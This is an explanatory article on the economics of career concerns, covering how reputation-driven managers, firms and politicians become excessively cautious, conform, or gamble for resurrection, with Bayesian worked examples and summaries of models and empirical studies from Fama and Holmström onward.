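# Career concerns, excessive caution, conformity and gambling for resurrection

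## Career concerns and the value of a reputation for ability

People have career concerns when their present choices are affected by wanting to appear capable to whoever decides their future pay or position. For example, fund managers choose investments knowing that clients will judge their skill by the returns, and ministers choose policies knowing that voters will judge their skill by the results. Economists study this motive because it can lead people to make decisions that aren't best for those they act for.

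The standard models have three roles. An agent chooses a project. A principal, such as the owners of a firm, bears the financial result. An evaluator observes what happened, revises an estimate of the agent's ability, and pays, promotes or dismisses the agent accordingly. The principal may also be the evaluator, but often the evaluator is an outsider, such as another employer who might hire a manager away. Neither the principal nor the evaluator knows the agent's ability for certain, and in the simplest models the agent doesn't either. In this literature, reputation means the probability the evaluator currently assigns to the agent being able.

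Economists have used career concerns to explain three patterns of behaviour. In excessive caution, an agent rejects a project that is good for the principal, because its result could damage the agent's reputation. In conformity, an agent makes the same choice as peers because of how the agent will be judged, even though another choice has better expected results. In gambling for resurrection, an agent takes a risk that is bad on average, because only a lucky result would save the agent's position and others bear much of the loss.

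### Fama and Holmström on whether reputation aligns interests

Fama (1980) argued in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* that managers who do not own their firms will still serve the owners, because the labour market lowers the future wages of those who perform badly. Holmström (1999) replied in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, written in 1982 and published almost unchanged 17 years later, that this discipline works only under narrow assumptions. He argued that when managers choose which risks to take, their concern for reputation can itself create a conflict of interest with the owners.

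In Fama's account, employers set a manager's wage at the output they expect, so slacking doesn't reduce the manager's pay in the same year. The poor result does lower what employers expect, and therefore what they pay, in later years. In the case Fama worked through, where interest rates are zero and expected output drifts at random, the effects of one year's result on all later wages add up to exactly that year's result, so the manager eventually bears the full loss from slacking. Fama called this "ex post settling up". It works only if employers must infer ability from performance, they use the evidence rationally, and wages change by enough to outweigh the temptation to slack. Fama conceded that the last condition, stated so generally, comes close to assuming the conclusion. The penalty is weaker for a manager near retirement, who has few future wages to lose. For a young economist it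 can be too heavy, since a weak article may hurt the author's reputation more than it hurts the publisher's sales.

Holmström built the explicit model that Fama had left out. In it, a manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the total, so extra effort looks like extra ability. Employers allow for the effort they expect, so working hard does not fool them, but a manager who eased off would look less able than they are. If ability never changes, employers eventually learn it, and the reason to work hard fades. If ability keeps shifting, effort settles at a steady level. That level is too low unless managers value future income as highly as present income, in which case it is efficient, as Fama had concluded.

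The two authors disagree mainly about how far career concerns induce effort, but on risk, Holmström pointed out a different problem. When ability is uncertain, an investment's results also provide evidence about the ability of the manager who chose it. The owners care about the project's financial return, while the manager cares about its effect on their own market value, and the two may have little to do with each other. The manager's choice depends on how results affect their reputation and how their reputation affects their reward.

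### How a result changes a reputation

Suppose that an able agent succeeds at a project with probability *a*, and a less able agent with a smaller probability *b*. If the agent's reputation is *r*, the overall chance of success is *p* = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the reputation after a success:

*r* after success = *ra* / *p*

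An agent's reputation after a success is the share of all successes that come from able agents. The reputation after a failure is the share of all failures that come from able agents, or *r*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *p*). For example, if an agent has a reputation of 0.5, and able agents succeed at a project 70% of the time and less able agents 30%, the project succeeds half the time overall. A success then raises the reputation to 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7, and a failure lowers it to 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3.

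The average of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.5, the agent's initial reputation. The expected new reputation equals the current one for every project, because when we multiply each possible new reputation by its probability and add the results, the denominators cancel, leaving *ra* + *r*(1 − *a*) = *r*. An evaluator who expected to think better of the agent tomorrow would already have reason to think better of the agent today. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that Bayes' rule sets no other limit, so any distribution of later beliefs that averages to the present one can arise from some test.

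Under this rule, a success and a failure can change a reputation by different amounts. At a routine task, where able agents succeed 90% of the time and less able agents 70%, a success raises a reputation of 0.5 only to about 0.56, while a failure lowers it to 0.25. The small gain is four times as likely as the large loss. At a long shot, where able agents succeed 20% of the time and less able agents 5%, a success raises the reputation from 0.5 to 0.8, while a failure lowers it only to about 0.46. In both cases, the average reputation after the outcome is still 0.5.

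The agent's reputation does not change on average from the evaluator's point of view, or from the agent's if the agent knows no more than the evaluator. An agent with private doubts about a project, however, can expect to lose reputation by undertaking it. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, model an adviser of this kind. A failed recommendation is recorded, whereas a project that nobody proposed leaves no record and does not affect reputation. An adviser who is only just confident enough to recommend a project is therefore better off, in terms of reputation, staying silent. The rest of this section covers the simpler case where agent and evaluator share the same information.

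### How reputation turns into reward

Career concerns can affect an agent's choice of project even if no project can raise or lower the agent's expected reputation. Agents care about the rewards that a reputation brings, and the average reward can change even when the average reputation cannot. Lukyanov (2025) formalizes this in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*. Let *V*(*r*) be the value to the agent of having reputation *r*, and suppose that the safe choice reveals nothing about ability. The career gain from taking the risk is then the average of *V* after the result, minus *V* now. Its sign depends on whether and how the graph of *V* bends.

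Suppose the agent's salary is $100,000 times their reputation, so the graph is a straight line. The safe choice earns them $50,000. The risky project described above earns them $70,000 or $30,000 with equal probability, which also averages $50,000. An agent who cares only about average income is indifferent between the two, and has no career reason to refuse whichever one the principal prefers.

A concave reward, one that rises more and more slowly as reputation grows, makes the agent cautious. If the salary is the same as before but the agent values income by its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk, the even chance of $70,000 or $30,000 is worth the same as about $47,900 for certain. The agent would give up roughly $2,100 of salary to avoid the project, however profitable it is for the firm.

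If the reward is convex, meaning that it rises faster as reputation improves, the agent prefers the risky project. Suppose salary is $100,000 times the square of reputation. The safe choice then pays $25,000, while the risky project pays either $49,000 or $9,000, an average of $29,000. An agent who cares only about average income would pay up to $4,000 to take the risky project.

The career effect depends as much on what the project reveals about the agent's ability as on the curvature of the salary schedule. If a milder project moved reputation only to 0.6 or 0.4, the cautious agent would pay about $500 to avoid it instead of $2,100, and the gain under the convex salary would fall from $4,000 to $1,000. Halving the swing in reputation thus cuts the career effect, which is calculated without the project's profits, to about a quarter.

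Each of the three shapes has some economic basis. In *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), employers compete for experts by paying each one their expected output, so the wage is linear in reputation. Even so, the reward is concave, because experts dislike uncertain income and cannot save, borrow or buy long-term insurance for their careers. With a linear or convex reward, experts in this model never hold back a recommendation that a client would act on. Holmström gives a reason the reward might be convex. Where firms assign jobs by perceived ability, a better reputation brings a better job as well as higher pay for the same work, so the returns to ability accelerate.

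The familiar claim that people who worry about their reputation play safe therefore needs a further assumption, such as risk aversion or private information. Lukyanov concludes that career concerns alone do not produce caution when the safe choice is uninformative and the record treats successes and failures alike.

### Retention thresholds

Many rewards for reputation change abruptly. An employer either keeps a manager or replaces them, and voters either re-elect a politician or do not. A retention threshold is the level of reputation or results below which the agent loses the position. *V* is flat below the threshold, jumps at it, and is flat again above it. Because this curve is neither concave nor convex, the same agent with the same project can either seek or avoid risk, depending on where the threshold lies.

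In this version of the earlier example, the agent cares only about keeping the job. The agent's reputation is still 0.5, and the project still moves it to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance.

| Retention threshold | Chance of keeping the job with the safe choice | Chance of keeping the job with the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

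With a threshold of 0.4, the agent would keep the job without the project. A success would add nothing and a failure would lead to dismissal, so the agent refuses. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent would lose the job without the project. A failure would leave the agent no worse off and a success saves the job half the time, so the agent accepts. In the top and bottom rows, no result can move the agent across the threshold, so the agent is indifferent. A threshold therefore distorts the choices only of people whom the next result could move across it.

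None of these percentages depends on what the project earns. The agent facing a threshold of 0.4 would turn down a project that was good for the owners on average, and the agent facing 0.6 would take one that was bad for them. *Inducing Leaders to take risky decisions* (Aghion and Jackson, 2014) starts with an agent whose reputation is above the threshold. The principal, an employer or an electorate, wants to replace incompetent leaders, and dismissal is its only tool. Fear of dismissal can then lead the leader to choose actions so safe that the principal learns nothing about the leader's competence from the results.

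An agent below the line who can choose among several projects will care a great deal about what kind of risk each one carries. The mathematics is the same as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's introductory example. A judge believes a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. Without an investigation, the prosecutor always loses. With an investigation that reveals the whole truth, the prosecutor wins 30% of the time. With the best investigation for the prosecutor, this rises to 60%, because the judge ends up either certain of innocence or exactly at 0.5, and so is never surer of guilt than a conviction requires.

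An agent in the prosecutor's position has a reputation of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6. The best project for this agent is one at which able people never fail and less able people succeed two times in three. It succeeds with probability five in six, which raises the agent's reputation to exactly 0.6, while failure reduces it to zero. The long shot described earlier would save the job only one time in eight. In general, an agent's best chance of keeping the job is their current reputation divided by the threshold, so an agent whose reputation has fallen to 0.1 can do no better than one in six. An agent just below the threshold can often keep the job by choosing a project that will probably succeed, but agents further below it have to accept longer odds.

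If an agent starts above a threshold of 0.4, failing at the long shot would leave their reputation at 0.46, so they would keep the job. An agent who would refuse the even gamble to protect their career has no such reason to refuse the long shot. Being above the threshold makes an agent avoid projects whose failure would push their reputation below it, not all projects that are likely to fail.

Career concerns can distort investment in opposite directions at different levels of reputation, even without a set cut-off for dismissal. *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation* (Caruana and Celentani, 2002) models managers who learn privately, once hired, whether they can tell good investments from bad. Firms compete for them with one-period contracts. Early in their careers, managers with a low reputation invest too much, those with an intermediate reputation invest too little, and those with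 a high reputation invest efficiently. Firms can tie pay to the investment's result, but this removes only part of the distortion.

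## Why managers avoid projects that reveal their ability

Firms often complain that their managers, particularly the younger ones, take too little risk. Holmström thought economists had not yet explained why owners and managers should disagree about risk. In earlier models, they disagreed only because owners tied managers' pay to profits to make them share the risk. But a large company doesn't need its managers to share risk. It could pay them a fixed salary and ask them to act in its interest, and they would have no reason to turn down a good project. Holmström answered that no company can fix a manager's salary for her whole career. If her results make her look talented, other employers will bid for her, so her later income depends on how her projects turn out even if her contract doesn't tie her pay to them.

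### Holmström's project-choice example

A manager looks for investments on behalf of a firm that cares only about average profit. She is either talented or not, and nobody, including her, knows which. She alone knows what investments are available. She can propose one to her superiors and prove its possible payoffs and chances of success, so she cannot make a bad project look good, but she can keep a good project to herself.

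Suppose her reputation is 0.5, and a project would succeed with probability 0.8 if she is talented and 0.4 if she is not. Overall, it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A success raises her reputation to 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667, and a failure cuts it to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Her average reputation afterwards is still 0.5, as Bayes' rule implies.

Employers pay in proportion to reputation, and this manager dislikes risk, so she values income by its square root. If she does not invest, her income is worth √0.5 = 0.707 to her. If she invests, it is worth √0.667 six times in ten and √0.25 four times in ten, which averages 0.690. She therefore prefers not to invest, even if the project would double the value of the firm. She will report that she found nothing worth proposing, and her superiors cannot prove that she did.

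Another project succeeds with probability 0.61 if she is talented and 0.59 if she is not. It also succeeds 60% of the time overall, but its result reveals almost nothing about her ability. Investing is worth 0.70707 to her, while doing nothing is worth 0.70711. The table compares four projects that all succeed 60% of the time, for a manager whose salary is $100,000 times her reputation.

| Chance of success if talented | Chance of success if not | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | Salary she would give up to avoid the project |
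|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.833 | 0 | $20,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.250 | $2,400 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.375 | $550 |
| 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.508 | 0.488 | $5 |

The firm ranks projects by their average profit. Suppose the 0.80/0.40 project makes $10 million if it succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails, for an average gain of $4 million. The 0.61/0.59 project makes $3 million or loses $4 million, for an average gain of $200,000. If the manager's superiors insist that she invest in something, she will propose the 0.61/0.59 project, even though it earns the firm $3.8 million less on average.

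The manager fears revealing information about herself, so she likes projects that can fail for reasons unconnected with her. The firm cares about the payoffs and the overall chance of success. For a given chance of success, it has no reason to care how much depends on her talent, unless it wants to learn her ability to give her the right job. Holmström concluded that she needs some stake in the profits. Shares would expose her to losses as well as gains, so he thought stock options might work better, but he left the question open.

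### Insurance, overinvestment and capital rationing

Holmström and Ricart i Costa (1986), in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, turned the example into a full model and worked out the best contract the firm could offer. As in the example, everyone learns about the manager's talent from the results of her investments, and she can withhold information about a project but not falsify it. If the firm simply pays her what it estimates she is worth, she blocks too many projects because she dislikes risk and fears finding out that she has little ability, as Rasmusen (1992) explains in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*.

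Later papers often cite the model only for this result, as a theory of managers who invest too little. But a manager who fears a pay cut would like insurance against it, and the firm is well placed to provide it. The firm can promise not to lower her wage after a failure, but it cannot make her give anything back after a success, because she would leave for a rival that paid her full value. The best available contract therefore guarantees a wage and pays more if her market value rises above it.

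Such a contract works like a financial option, whose holder gains when the price of an asset rises but doesn't lose when it falls. Here the asset is the manager's human capital, the value of her skills to employers. An option is worth more when the asset's price varies more, so a manager with this contract wants her reputation to vary more too.

Suppose the guarantee equals her present salary of $50,000, and she takes the 0.80/0.40 project. She earns $66,700 after a success and $50,000 after a failure, an average of $60,000, so investing gains her $10,000 on average, whatever it does for the firm. In table order, the four projects now pay her an average of $70,000, $60,000, $55,000 and $50,500. She now prefers the most revealing project, which she would have paid the most to avoid without the guarantee. An employer would have to recover the cost of the guarantee, for instance by paying her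 less at the start, but she would still gain from having her ability tested.

So the insured manager wants to invest too much, and the firm rations capital in response. Headquarters turns down some projects even though it expects them to earn more than the cost of capital, the return that investors require. In the 1984 working-paper version, the contract may also include a bonus for investing, which makes sense if the manager could otherwise keep a project to herself. Holmström and Ricart i Costa showed that rationing does strictly better than charging managers an internal price for capital and letting them decide how much to use. They offered this as one reason why so many companies control investment budgets from the centre.

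The managers ask for more money to invest than they get, and headquarters turns down some profitable projects. Someone who looked only at the firm's investments might wrongly conclude that the managers were timid. In the model, managers are timid only where the firm gives them no insurance. How often that happens depends on whether employers can keep a promise not to cut pay, and on whether they can dismiss a manager instead.

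### Caution in managers who do not mind risk

The manager in these models turns down good projects only because she dislikes risk. Holmström's second example drops risk aversion and instead gives the manager private knowledge that she cannot prove, and investment collapses. *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* (Stratton, 2026) also drops risk aversion, but changes who can see the results.

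Stratton focuses mainly on middle managers, whose own employers can see how well they have done but the rest of the labour market cannot. A procurement manager, for example, can show anyone the prices she negotiated, but the quality of the goods and the reliability of the suppliers are much harder to demonstrate to another employer or a court.

After a bad year, a manager's employer expects less from her and cuts her wage. She can leave, but that doesn't help much, because other employers know that people who have done badly are the most likely to leave. After a good year, she is worth more to her employer, but outsiders don't know it, so no rival bids for her and she gets only the part of the gain she can bargain for. Her wage therefore falls by the full drop in her expected value to her employer, but rises by only part of any increase.

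Suppose she earns $50,000, can bargain for a quarter of any rise in her value to the firm, and is considering the 0.80/0.40 project. A failure cuts her wage to $25,000. A success makes her worth $66,700 to her employer but raises her wage only to about $54,200. She would earn $42,500 on average with the project, so even if she cared only about average income, she would give up as much as $7,500 to avoid it. That is about three times as much as the risk-averse manager in Holmström's competitive market would give up.

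Stratton expects such managers to choose work whose results depend little on ability, such as picking bonds rather than stocks. They will also prefer large joint projects in which nobody can tell who was responsible, and they will continue existing programmes rather than start new ones. Copying other managers also helps them hide their own ability. Managers are most cautious when few people can see their performance, when they have little bargaining power, and when their jobs are insecure.

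The firm misses out on projects with better expected results. It also learns less about what its managers are good at, so it later assigns them to the wrong work. In Holmström's example the firm does not care how revealing a project is, whereas in Stratton's model it wants the information that the manager is trying to suppress.

Even so, the firm may not want to remove the cause of this caution. In the numerical example, the $7,500 that the manager loses goes to her employer, which after a success employs a manager worth $66,700 for $54,200. Economists call this an information rent, a profit that comes from knowing something competitors do not. An employer could make managers bolder by fixing their wages, hiring them for fixed terms, or committing to certify their quality publicly, but each of these policies gives up some of the rent to the outside labour market. If both sides could commit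 to a long contract at a fixed wage, managers would take the right risks, but employers generally cannot hold workers to a promise to stay. When commitment is only partial, the firm's best policy usually leaves managers with some reason to be cautious.

Stratton has two objections to the older explanation, which assumes that managers dislike risk. The first is that this assumption makes it unsurprising that they avoid risky projects. The second is that it doesn't explain why companies become more cautious as they grow. Risk aversion can explain why a manager is more cautious than the shareholders of a large company, who spread their money over many firms. But the owner of a small firm depends on it for a living and should be just as cautious as the manager. Stratton cites research finding that large firms do a disproportionately small share of new product development, and that going public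 lowers the quality of a firm's own innovation.

The argument about size is weaker against Holmström's version than against risk aversion in general. The owner of a small firm may dislike risk, but also collects the profits and will accept a good enough project. Holmström's manager collects none of the profits, so even a slight dislike of risk makes her refuse. Firms usually separate ownership from management as they grow, and his model would predict more caution when they do.

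### Rare outside offers and job security

Stratton's result does not require secrecy. Stratton's later paper, *Motivation Under Monopsony* (2026), derives the same lopsided wages in a labour market where everyone can see performance but outside offers are rare. The current wage stays in place unless one side can credibly threaten to end the employment. An employer can make that threat whenever the worker is no longer worth her wage, but the worker can make it only when she has another offer.

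In the simplest version, the worker lives for two periods and has a probability *q* of getting an outside offer in the second. If one extra unit of output today raises her expected future output by *ρ*, then bad performance lowers her expected wage at the rate *ρ*, while good performance raises it only at the rate *qρ*. When *q* is 1, the two rates are equal, and a risk-neutral worker has no reason to avoid risk. The lower *q* is, the more output she will sacrifice for a safe result.

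In the full model, employers revise their view of a worker continuously, but her wage still changes only when one side can credibly threaten to end the job. The least secure workers, whose employers are close to demanding a pay cut, work hard and are the most cautious. As a worker's reputation rises further above that point, her choice of risk approaches the efficient one, but she works less hard, because extra success raises her wage only when an outside offer comes. Stratton's rough calculation, based on published estimates of how often offers arrive, is that the rarity of offers reduces the reward for better performance by about 20% for the most secure workers.

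Stratton's result depends on how wages are set. If the worker and employer ignored the old wage and bargained afresh each period, the worker would receive a constant share of whatever she was worth. Good and bad news would then affect her wage equally, and the caution would disappear. Stratton argues that the existing wage is the normal starting point in continuing jobs, and that bargaining afresh better describes temporary work.

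A promise never to cut wages has opposite effects in the two theories. In Holmström and Ricart i Costa's model, the manager keeps both her job and her guaranteed wage after a failure, so she looks for projects that will test her. In Stratton's model, an employer who can't cut her pay dismisses her instead, so she usually becomes more cautious. However, a worker who already expects to fall just short of keeping her job may gamble to save it.

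Some evidence supports the premise of lopsided pay. Stratton cites studies of security analysts, fund managers and executives in which employers punished poor performance more than they rewarded good performance. One prediction also has some support. Gjergji Cici and colleagues found that fund managers tended to take less risk when noncompete agreements restricted their movement. This fits a model in which outside offers matter, but such agreements also make dismissal more costly, so a manager who only feared losing her income might react the same way.

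### Risk aversion and rational rejection

A manager who worries about her reputation may still accept financial risk. The 0.61/0.59 project could make or lose a large amount of money, but Holmström's manager would hardly object to it, because the result would reveal little about her ability. A manager with ordinary risk aversion and a bonus tied to profits would refuse it. Holmström's manager would refuse a small pilot project that risked little money but clearly tested her skill, while the manager with the bonus would accept it. Many real choices are consistent with both motives. Buying bonds rather than stocks, for example, reduces both the financial risk and how much the result reveals about the buyer.

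In Eric Rasmusen's explanation, which requires neither motive, the decision-maker wants only to maximize expected profit and compares new proposals with an existing policy whose value the firm already knows. Staff estimate the value of each proposal, and are as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. But among proposals that look unusually good, more than half have been overestimated. Their true value is on average closer to that of an ordinary proposal than the estimates suggest. This is called regression to the mean. A sensible manager allows for it and accepts only proposals that look clearly better than the existing policy.

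Let *s* be the value of the existing policy, *m* the average value of new proposals, *v* the standard deviation of their true values, and *e* the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. If values and errors are normally distributed, the lowest estimate the firm should accept is

*s* + (*e*² / *v*²)(*s* − *m*)

In one of Rasmusen's examples, the existing policy is worth 100 and the average proposal is worth 90. The true values of proposals and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 15, so the best guess for any proposal is halfway between its estimate and 90. A proposal estimated at 110 is therefore worth 100 on average, the same as the existing policy, and the firm should reject anything with a lower estimate. A proposal estimated at 106, for example, is worth only 98 on average. An outsider who took the estimates at face value would see the firm turn down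 an apparent improvement of 6% and blame timid managers.

Rasmusen calculated that risk aversion alone would produce the same threshold of 110 only if the manager demanded about four times as much compensation for risk as stock market investors do. The two explanations also predict different responses when the true values of new proposals vary more widely. Rasmusen's manager lowers the threshold, because a high estimate is then more likely to be genuine, whereas a risk-averse manager raises it.

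Rasmusen's model also predicts that successful firms will be more conservative than struggling ones. If the existing policy in the example were worth 110 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 130, so the required margin would double from 10 to 20. The leading firm also does less research and is less likely to improve on the best practice in its industry. The model assumes that neither firm's policy affects the other's profits, so the leader's caution is not an attempt to protect its lead.

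The argument fails if the firm is equally unsure about its existing policy, because then both estimates need correcting. It also weakens if the firm can quickly reverse a change, since a short trial is a good way to find out what a proposal is worth. Where the argument holds, rejecting an apparently good proposal is not excessive caution in the career-concerns sense, because the firm loses nothing on average. The decision to reject also shouldn't depend on whether the people who judge the manager will see the result, whereas a manager protecting her reputation would be bolder if the result were hidden from them.

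Data on forecasts give Rasmusen's account mixed support. He cites a survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies in which 80% thought revenue forecasts for proposed investments were too high. About as many of them blamed deliberate exaggeration (37%) as inexperience (36%), so some of the discounting may be a defence against staff who oversell their projects. Rasmusen's theory also implies that adopted projects should do worse than forecast on average. At one large company, forecasts for 57 new products and processes from the early 1960s were too optimistic in 26 cases, too pessimistic in 25 and within 10% of the result in the other six. Rasmusen suggested that the unusually strong growth of that decade may have made reasonable forecasts look pessimistic.

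## How private knowledge leads to too little or too much risk

A manager usually knows more about a project than the people who will judge her by it, and she may also know more about her own ability. If she knows only how promising the project is, she tends to invest too little, even if she doesn't mind risk, but she tends to invest too much if she also knows how able she is.

### Knowing more about the project

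In Holmström's second example, a single project earns 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. An untalented manager succeeds half the time. A talented one succeeds with probability *s*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The manager sees *s* but cannot prove it to anyone, and she doesn't know whether she is talented.

Holmström rescales *s* to a signal *z* = 2*s* − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. If the manager's reputation is 0.5, the project succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.25*z* and earns 0.5*z* on average, so the firm wants her to invest whenever *z* is above 0. She cares only about her expected later wage, which is proportional to her reputation.

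Suppose employers expect her to use the firm's cutoff of 0. When she invests, they know only that *z* lies between 0 and 1, so they give a talented manager a 0.75 chance of success. By Bayes' rule, a success raises her reputation to 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, and a failure lowers it to 0.125 / 0.375 = 0.333. If she doesn't invest, it stays at 0.5, because the quality of the available project has nothing to do with her talent. Her average reputation if she invests is

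0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25*z*) + 0.333 × (0.5 − 0.25*z*) = 0.467 + 0.067*z*

This reaches 0.5 only when *z* is 0.5, so she turns down every profitable project with a signal between 0 and 0.5.

Employers treat each investment as if its signal were the average among accepted projects. A manager whose signal is below that average knows that her project is more likely to fail than employers think, and that they will blame her too much if it does. She therefore invests only if her signal is at least that average. But if employers come to expect a cutoff of 0.5, the average signal among accepted projects rises to 0.75, and a failure reflects even worse on the manager. The table shows a few steps of this process. Its last column compares the firm's average profit with what it would earn at a cutoff of 0.

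| Cutoff employers expect | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | Cutoff the manager uses | Share of possible profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.875 | 23% |
| 0.875 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.9375 | 12% |

The manager's cutoff matches the one employers expect only when it reaches 1, at which point nobody invests. Holmström likened this to George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality, so owners of better cars withdraw, which lowers the average quality and then the price. In Holmström's model, managers with the weakest projects decline to invest, which raises the standard that employers apply to everyone else.

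The complete collapse depends on the manager having no stake in the project. Holmström sets the manager's later wage equal to her expected contribution to one similar project. With that wage, a 3% share of the current project's profit or loss would stop the process at a cutoff of about 0.47. The firm would still lose some good projects, but it would keep more than three quarters of the possible profit.

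Another remedy is to let the manager prove how good the project is. Chen (2015), in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, showed that a manager who doesn't know her own ability will then reveal the project's quality and make the efficient choice. In Holmström's example, managers with the weakest projects would disclose first, since they want employers to know that failure was always likely. The managers with the next weakest projects then have the same reason to disclose, and so on. Employers can then judge each result against the true odds, and investing no longer lowers anyone's expected reputation. In Holmström's first example, managers refused projects even though they could prove their quality, but only because they disliked risk.

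Private knowledge about a project can instead lead to too much risk once the project is under way, because stopping it would publicly admit failure. *Experimenting with Career Concerns* (Halac and Kremer, 2018) models a manager who keeps learning privately about a project and may delay quitting to protect his reputation. A banker, for example, may roll over a bad loan so that nobody sees it default.

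### Knowing more about oneself

Holmström noticed that a manager who knew she was undervalued might take risks to prove herself, and that risk taking would then signal talent. Chen's model builds on this idea. An agent chooses between a safe project with a known return and a risky one that is more likely to succeed if it is good and the agent is able. As in Holmström's example, the agent privately knows the project's quality. If she also knows her own ability, she always takes too much risk, whatever the shape of her reward.

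An able agent can expect to succeed at some projects that a less able agent should decline. Evaluators therefore see the risky choice as a sign of confidence and the safe choice as a sign of weakness. Suppose 80 of 100 able agents take the risky project and 56 succeed, while 40 of 100 less able agents take it and 20 succeed.

| What the evaluator sees | Able agents | Less able agents | Reputation |
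|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, success | 56 | 20 | 0.74 |
| Risky project, failure | 24 | 20 | 0.55 |
| Safe project | 20 | 60 | 0.25 |

Chen proves that an agent who tries a risky project and fails ends up with a better reputation than one who never tried, whenever a higher chance of success at the project makes it more likely that the agent is able. A risk-averse agent would normally avoid a gamble that could leave her worse off than doing nothing, but here neither success nor failure would, so the curvature of her reward no longer determines whether she takes too much risk. She will accept some projects that are worse for the principal than the safe choice. A lawyer might go to trial when the client would do better to settle, or a surgeon might operate when drugs would be the better treatment.

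Chen finds that an agent who knows her own ability still overinvests even when she can prove the project's quality. If everyone can see that the project is reasonably good, turning it down suggests even more strongly that she doubts her ability.

Fu and Li (2014), in *Reputation-concerned policy makers and institutional status quo bias*, reach a similar result for politicians who know their own competence and choose between the status quo and a reform. Incompetent politicians' reforms do harm on average, but they still undertake some because competent politicians carry out every reform they are allowed to. Suppose half of politicians are competent, competent politicians succeed at 90% of reforms and incompetent ones at 50%, and reform is permitted half the time. Fu and Li's equations then imply that incompetent politicians undertake about 78% of the reforms open to them. A politician's reputation,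 meaning the perceived probability that they are competent, is 0.45 after keeping the status quo, 0.70 after a successful reform and 0.20 after a failed one. Failure therefore damages reputation, but an incompetent politician's expected reputation is the same whether they attempt a reform or keep the status quo.

The effect of transparency depends on what the public learns. When voters are more likely to find out which reforms a politician passed up, inaction looks worse, so incompetent politicians reform more often, and above a certain level of transparency they undertake every reform they can. Incompetent politicians hold back when voters are more likely to learn how a reform turned out. Fu and Li also find that the best rule for a legislature blocks some beneficial reforms, because a politician who does nothing then looks less suspicious.

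### When evaluators see only the results

An agent cannot signal confidence by taking a risk that nobody sees. *The Ecology of Risk Taking* (Degeorge, Moselle and Zeckhauser, 2004) models firms that know whether they are good or bad and choose between lotteries, which are sets of possible earnings with known probabilities. Investors see the earnings but not the lottery, use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the firm is good, and price its shares accordingly. In the main example, half the firms are good. The last column gives the average probability investors assign to the firm being good when they expect good firms to play safe and bad firms to gamble.

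| Firm and choice | Possible earnings | Average earnings | Average reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, safe | 3 for certain | 3.00 | 0.84 |
| Good, risky | 2 (19%), 3 (60%) or 4 (21%) | 3.02 | 0.71 |
| Bad, safe | 2 for certain | 2.00 | 0 |
| Bad, risky | 1 (21%), 2 (60%) or 3 (19%) | 1.98 | 0.16 |

If investors could recognize good firms, each firm would choose the lottery with the higher average earnings, so good firms would take the risk and bad firms would play safe. Concern for reputation reverses these choices. Good firms play safe to avoid an unlucky result that would make them look bad, while bad firms gamble because earnings of 3 would let them pass for good ones.

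The choices also depend on how common good firms are. When only 10% are good, investors assume that a firm earning 3 is probably a bad one that got lucky. A good firm would have a reputation of about 0.26 if it played safe, but would average about 0.37 if it gambled, because only good firms ever earn 4. Both kinds of firm therefore gamble. In the paper's fuller model, when most firms are good and the two kinds don't differ much, both play safe, because a bad firm will probably be taken for a good one anyway.

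Degeorge and his co-authors tested their main prediction on 2,462 American firms between 1975 and 1998. They measured quality by Tobin's *q*, which compares a firm's market value with the book value of its assets, and risk by how far earnings strayed from their trend. Better firms generally had steadier earnings. The correlation between quality and risk was between −0.34 and −0.41 in one group of manufacturers, but close to zero in transport, communication and utilities. These results fit the model, but they don't show that firms chose their risks to impress investors, because investors may simply pay more for steady earnings. The authors also divided each firm's variability by its average earnings, which makes more profitable firms look steadier.

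A laboratory experiment in *Why Genius Leads to Adversity* (Katok and Siemsen, 2011) gives more direct evidence about motive. Katok and Siemsen assigned participants in Cologne high or low ability, told them which they had, and let them choose between an easier and a harder task. A second participant then decided how large a promotion to give them. When promotion depended on the chance of success, high-ability participants succeeded 89% of the time and low-ability ones 58%. When it depended on how able they seemed, both groups chose the harder task more often, and their success rates fell to 83% and 44%.

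Katok and Siemsen also tried two remedies. A bonus for success raised the low-ability group's success rate from 44% to 53%, and showing evaluators both of the available tasks raised it to 52%. Neither helped the high-ability group. Showing both tasks had opposite effects in different conditions, so the average improvement may not conflict with Fu and Li's warning about revealing rejected options. When evaluators could see both tasks, the low-ability group chose the harder one more often where it was good for an able person's reputation (28% of the time, up from 22%), but less often where it was less useful to an able person (22%, down from 36%). Low-ability participants were partly imitating the able, which led to more risk only where the able had reason to take it. The researchers told participants their ability, so the experiment shows how people behave when they know their ability but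 not how often they know it.

### Telling which distortion to expect

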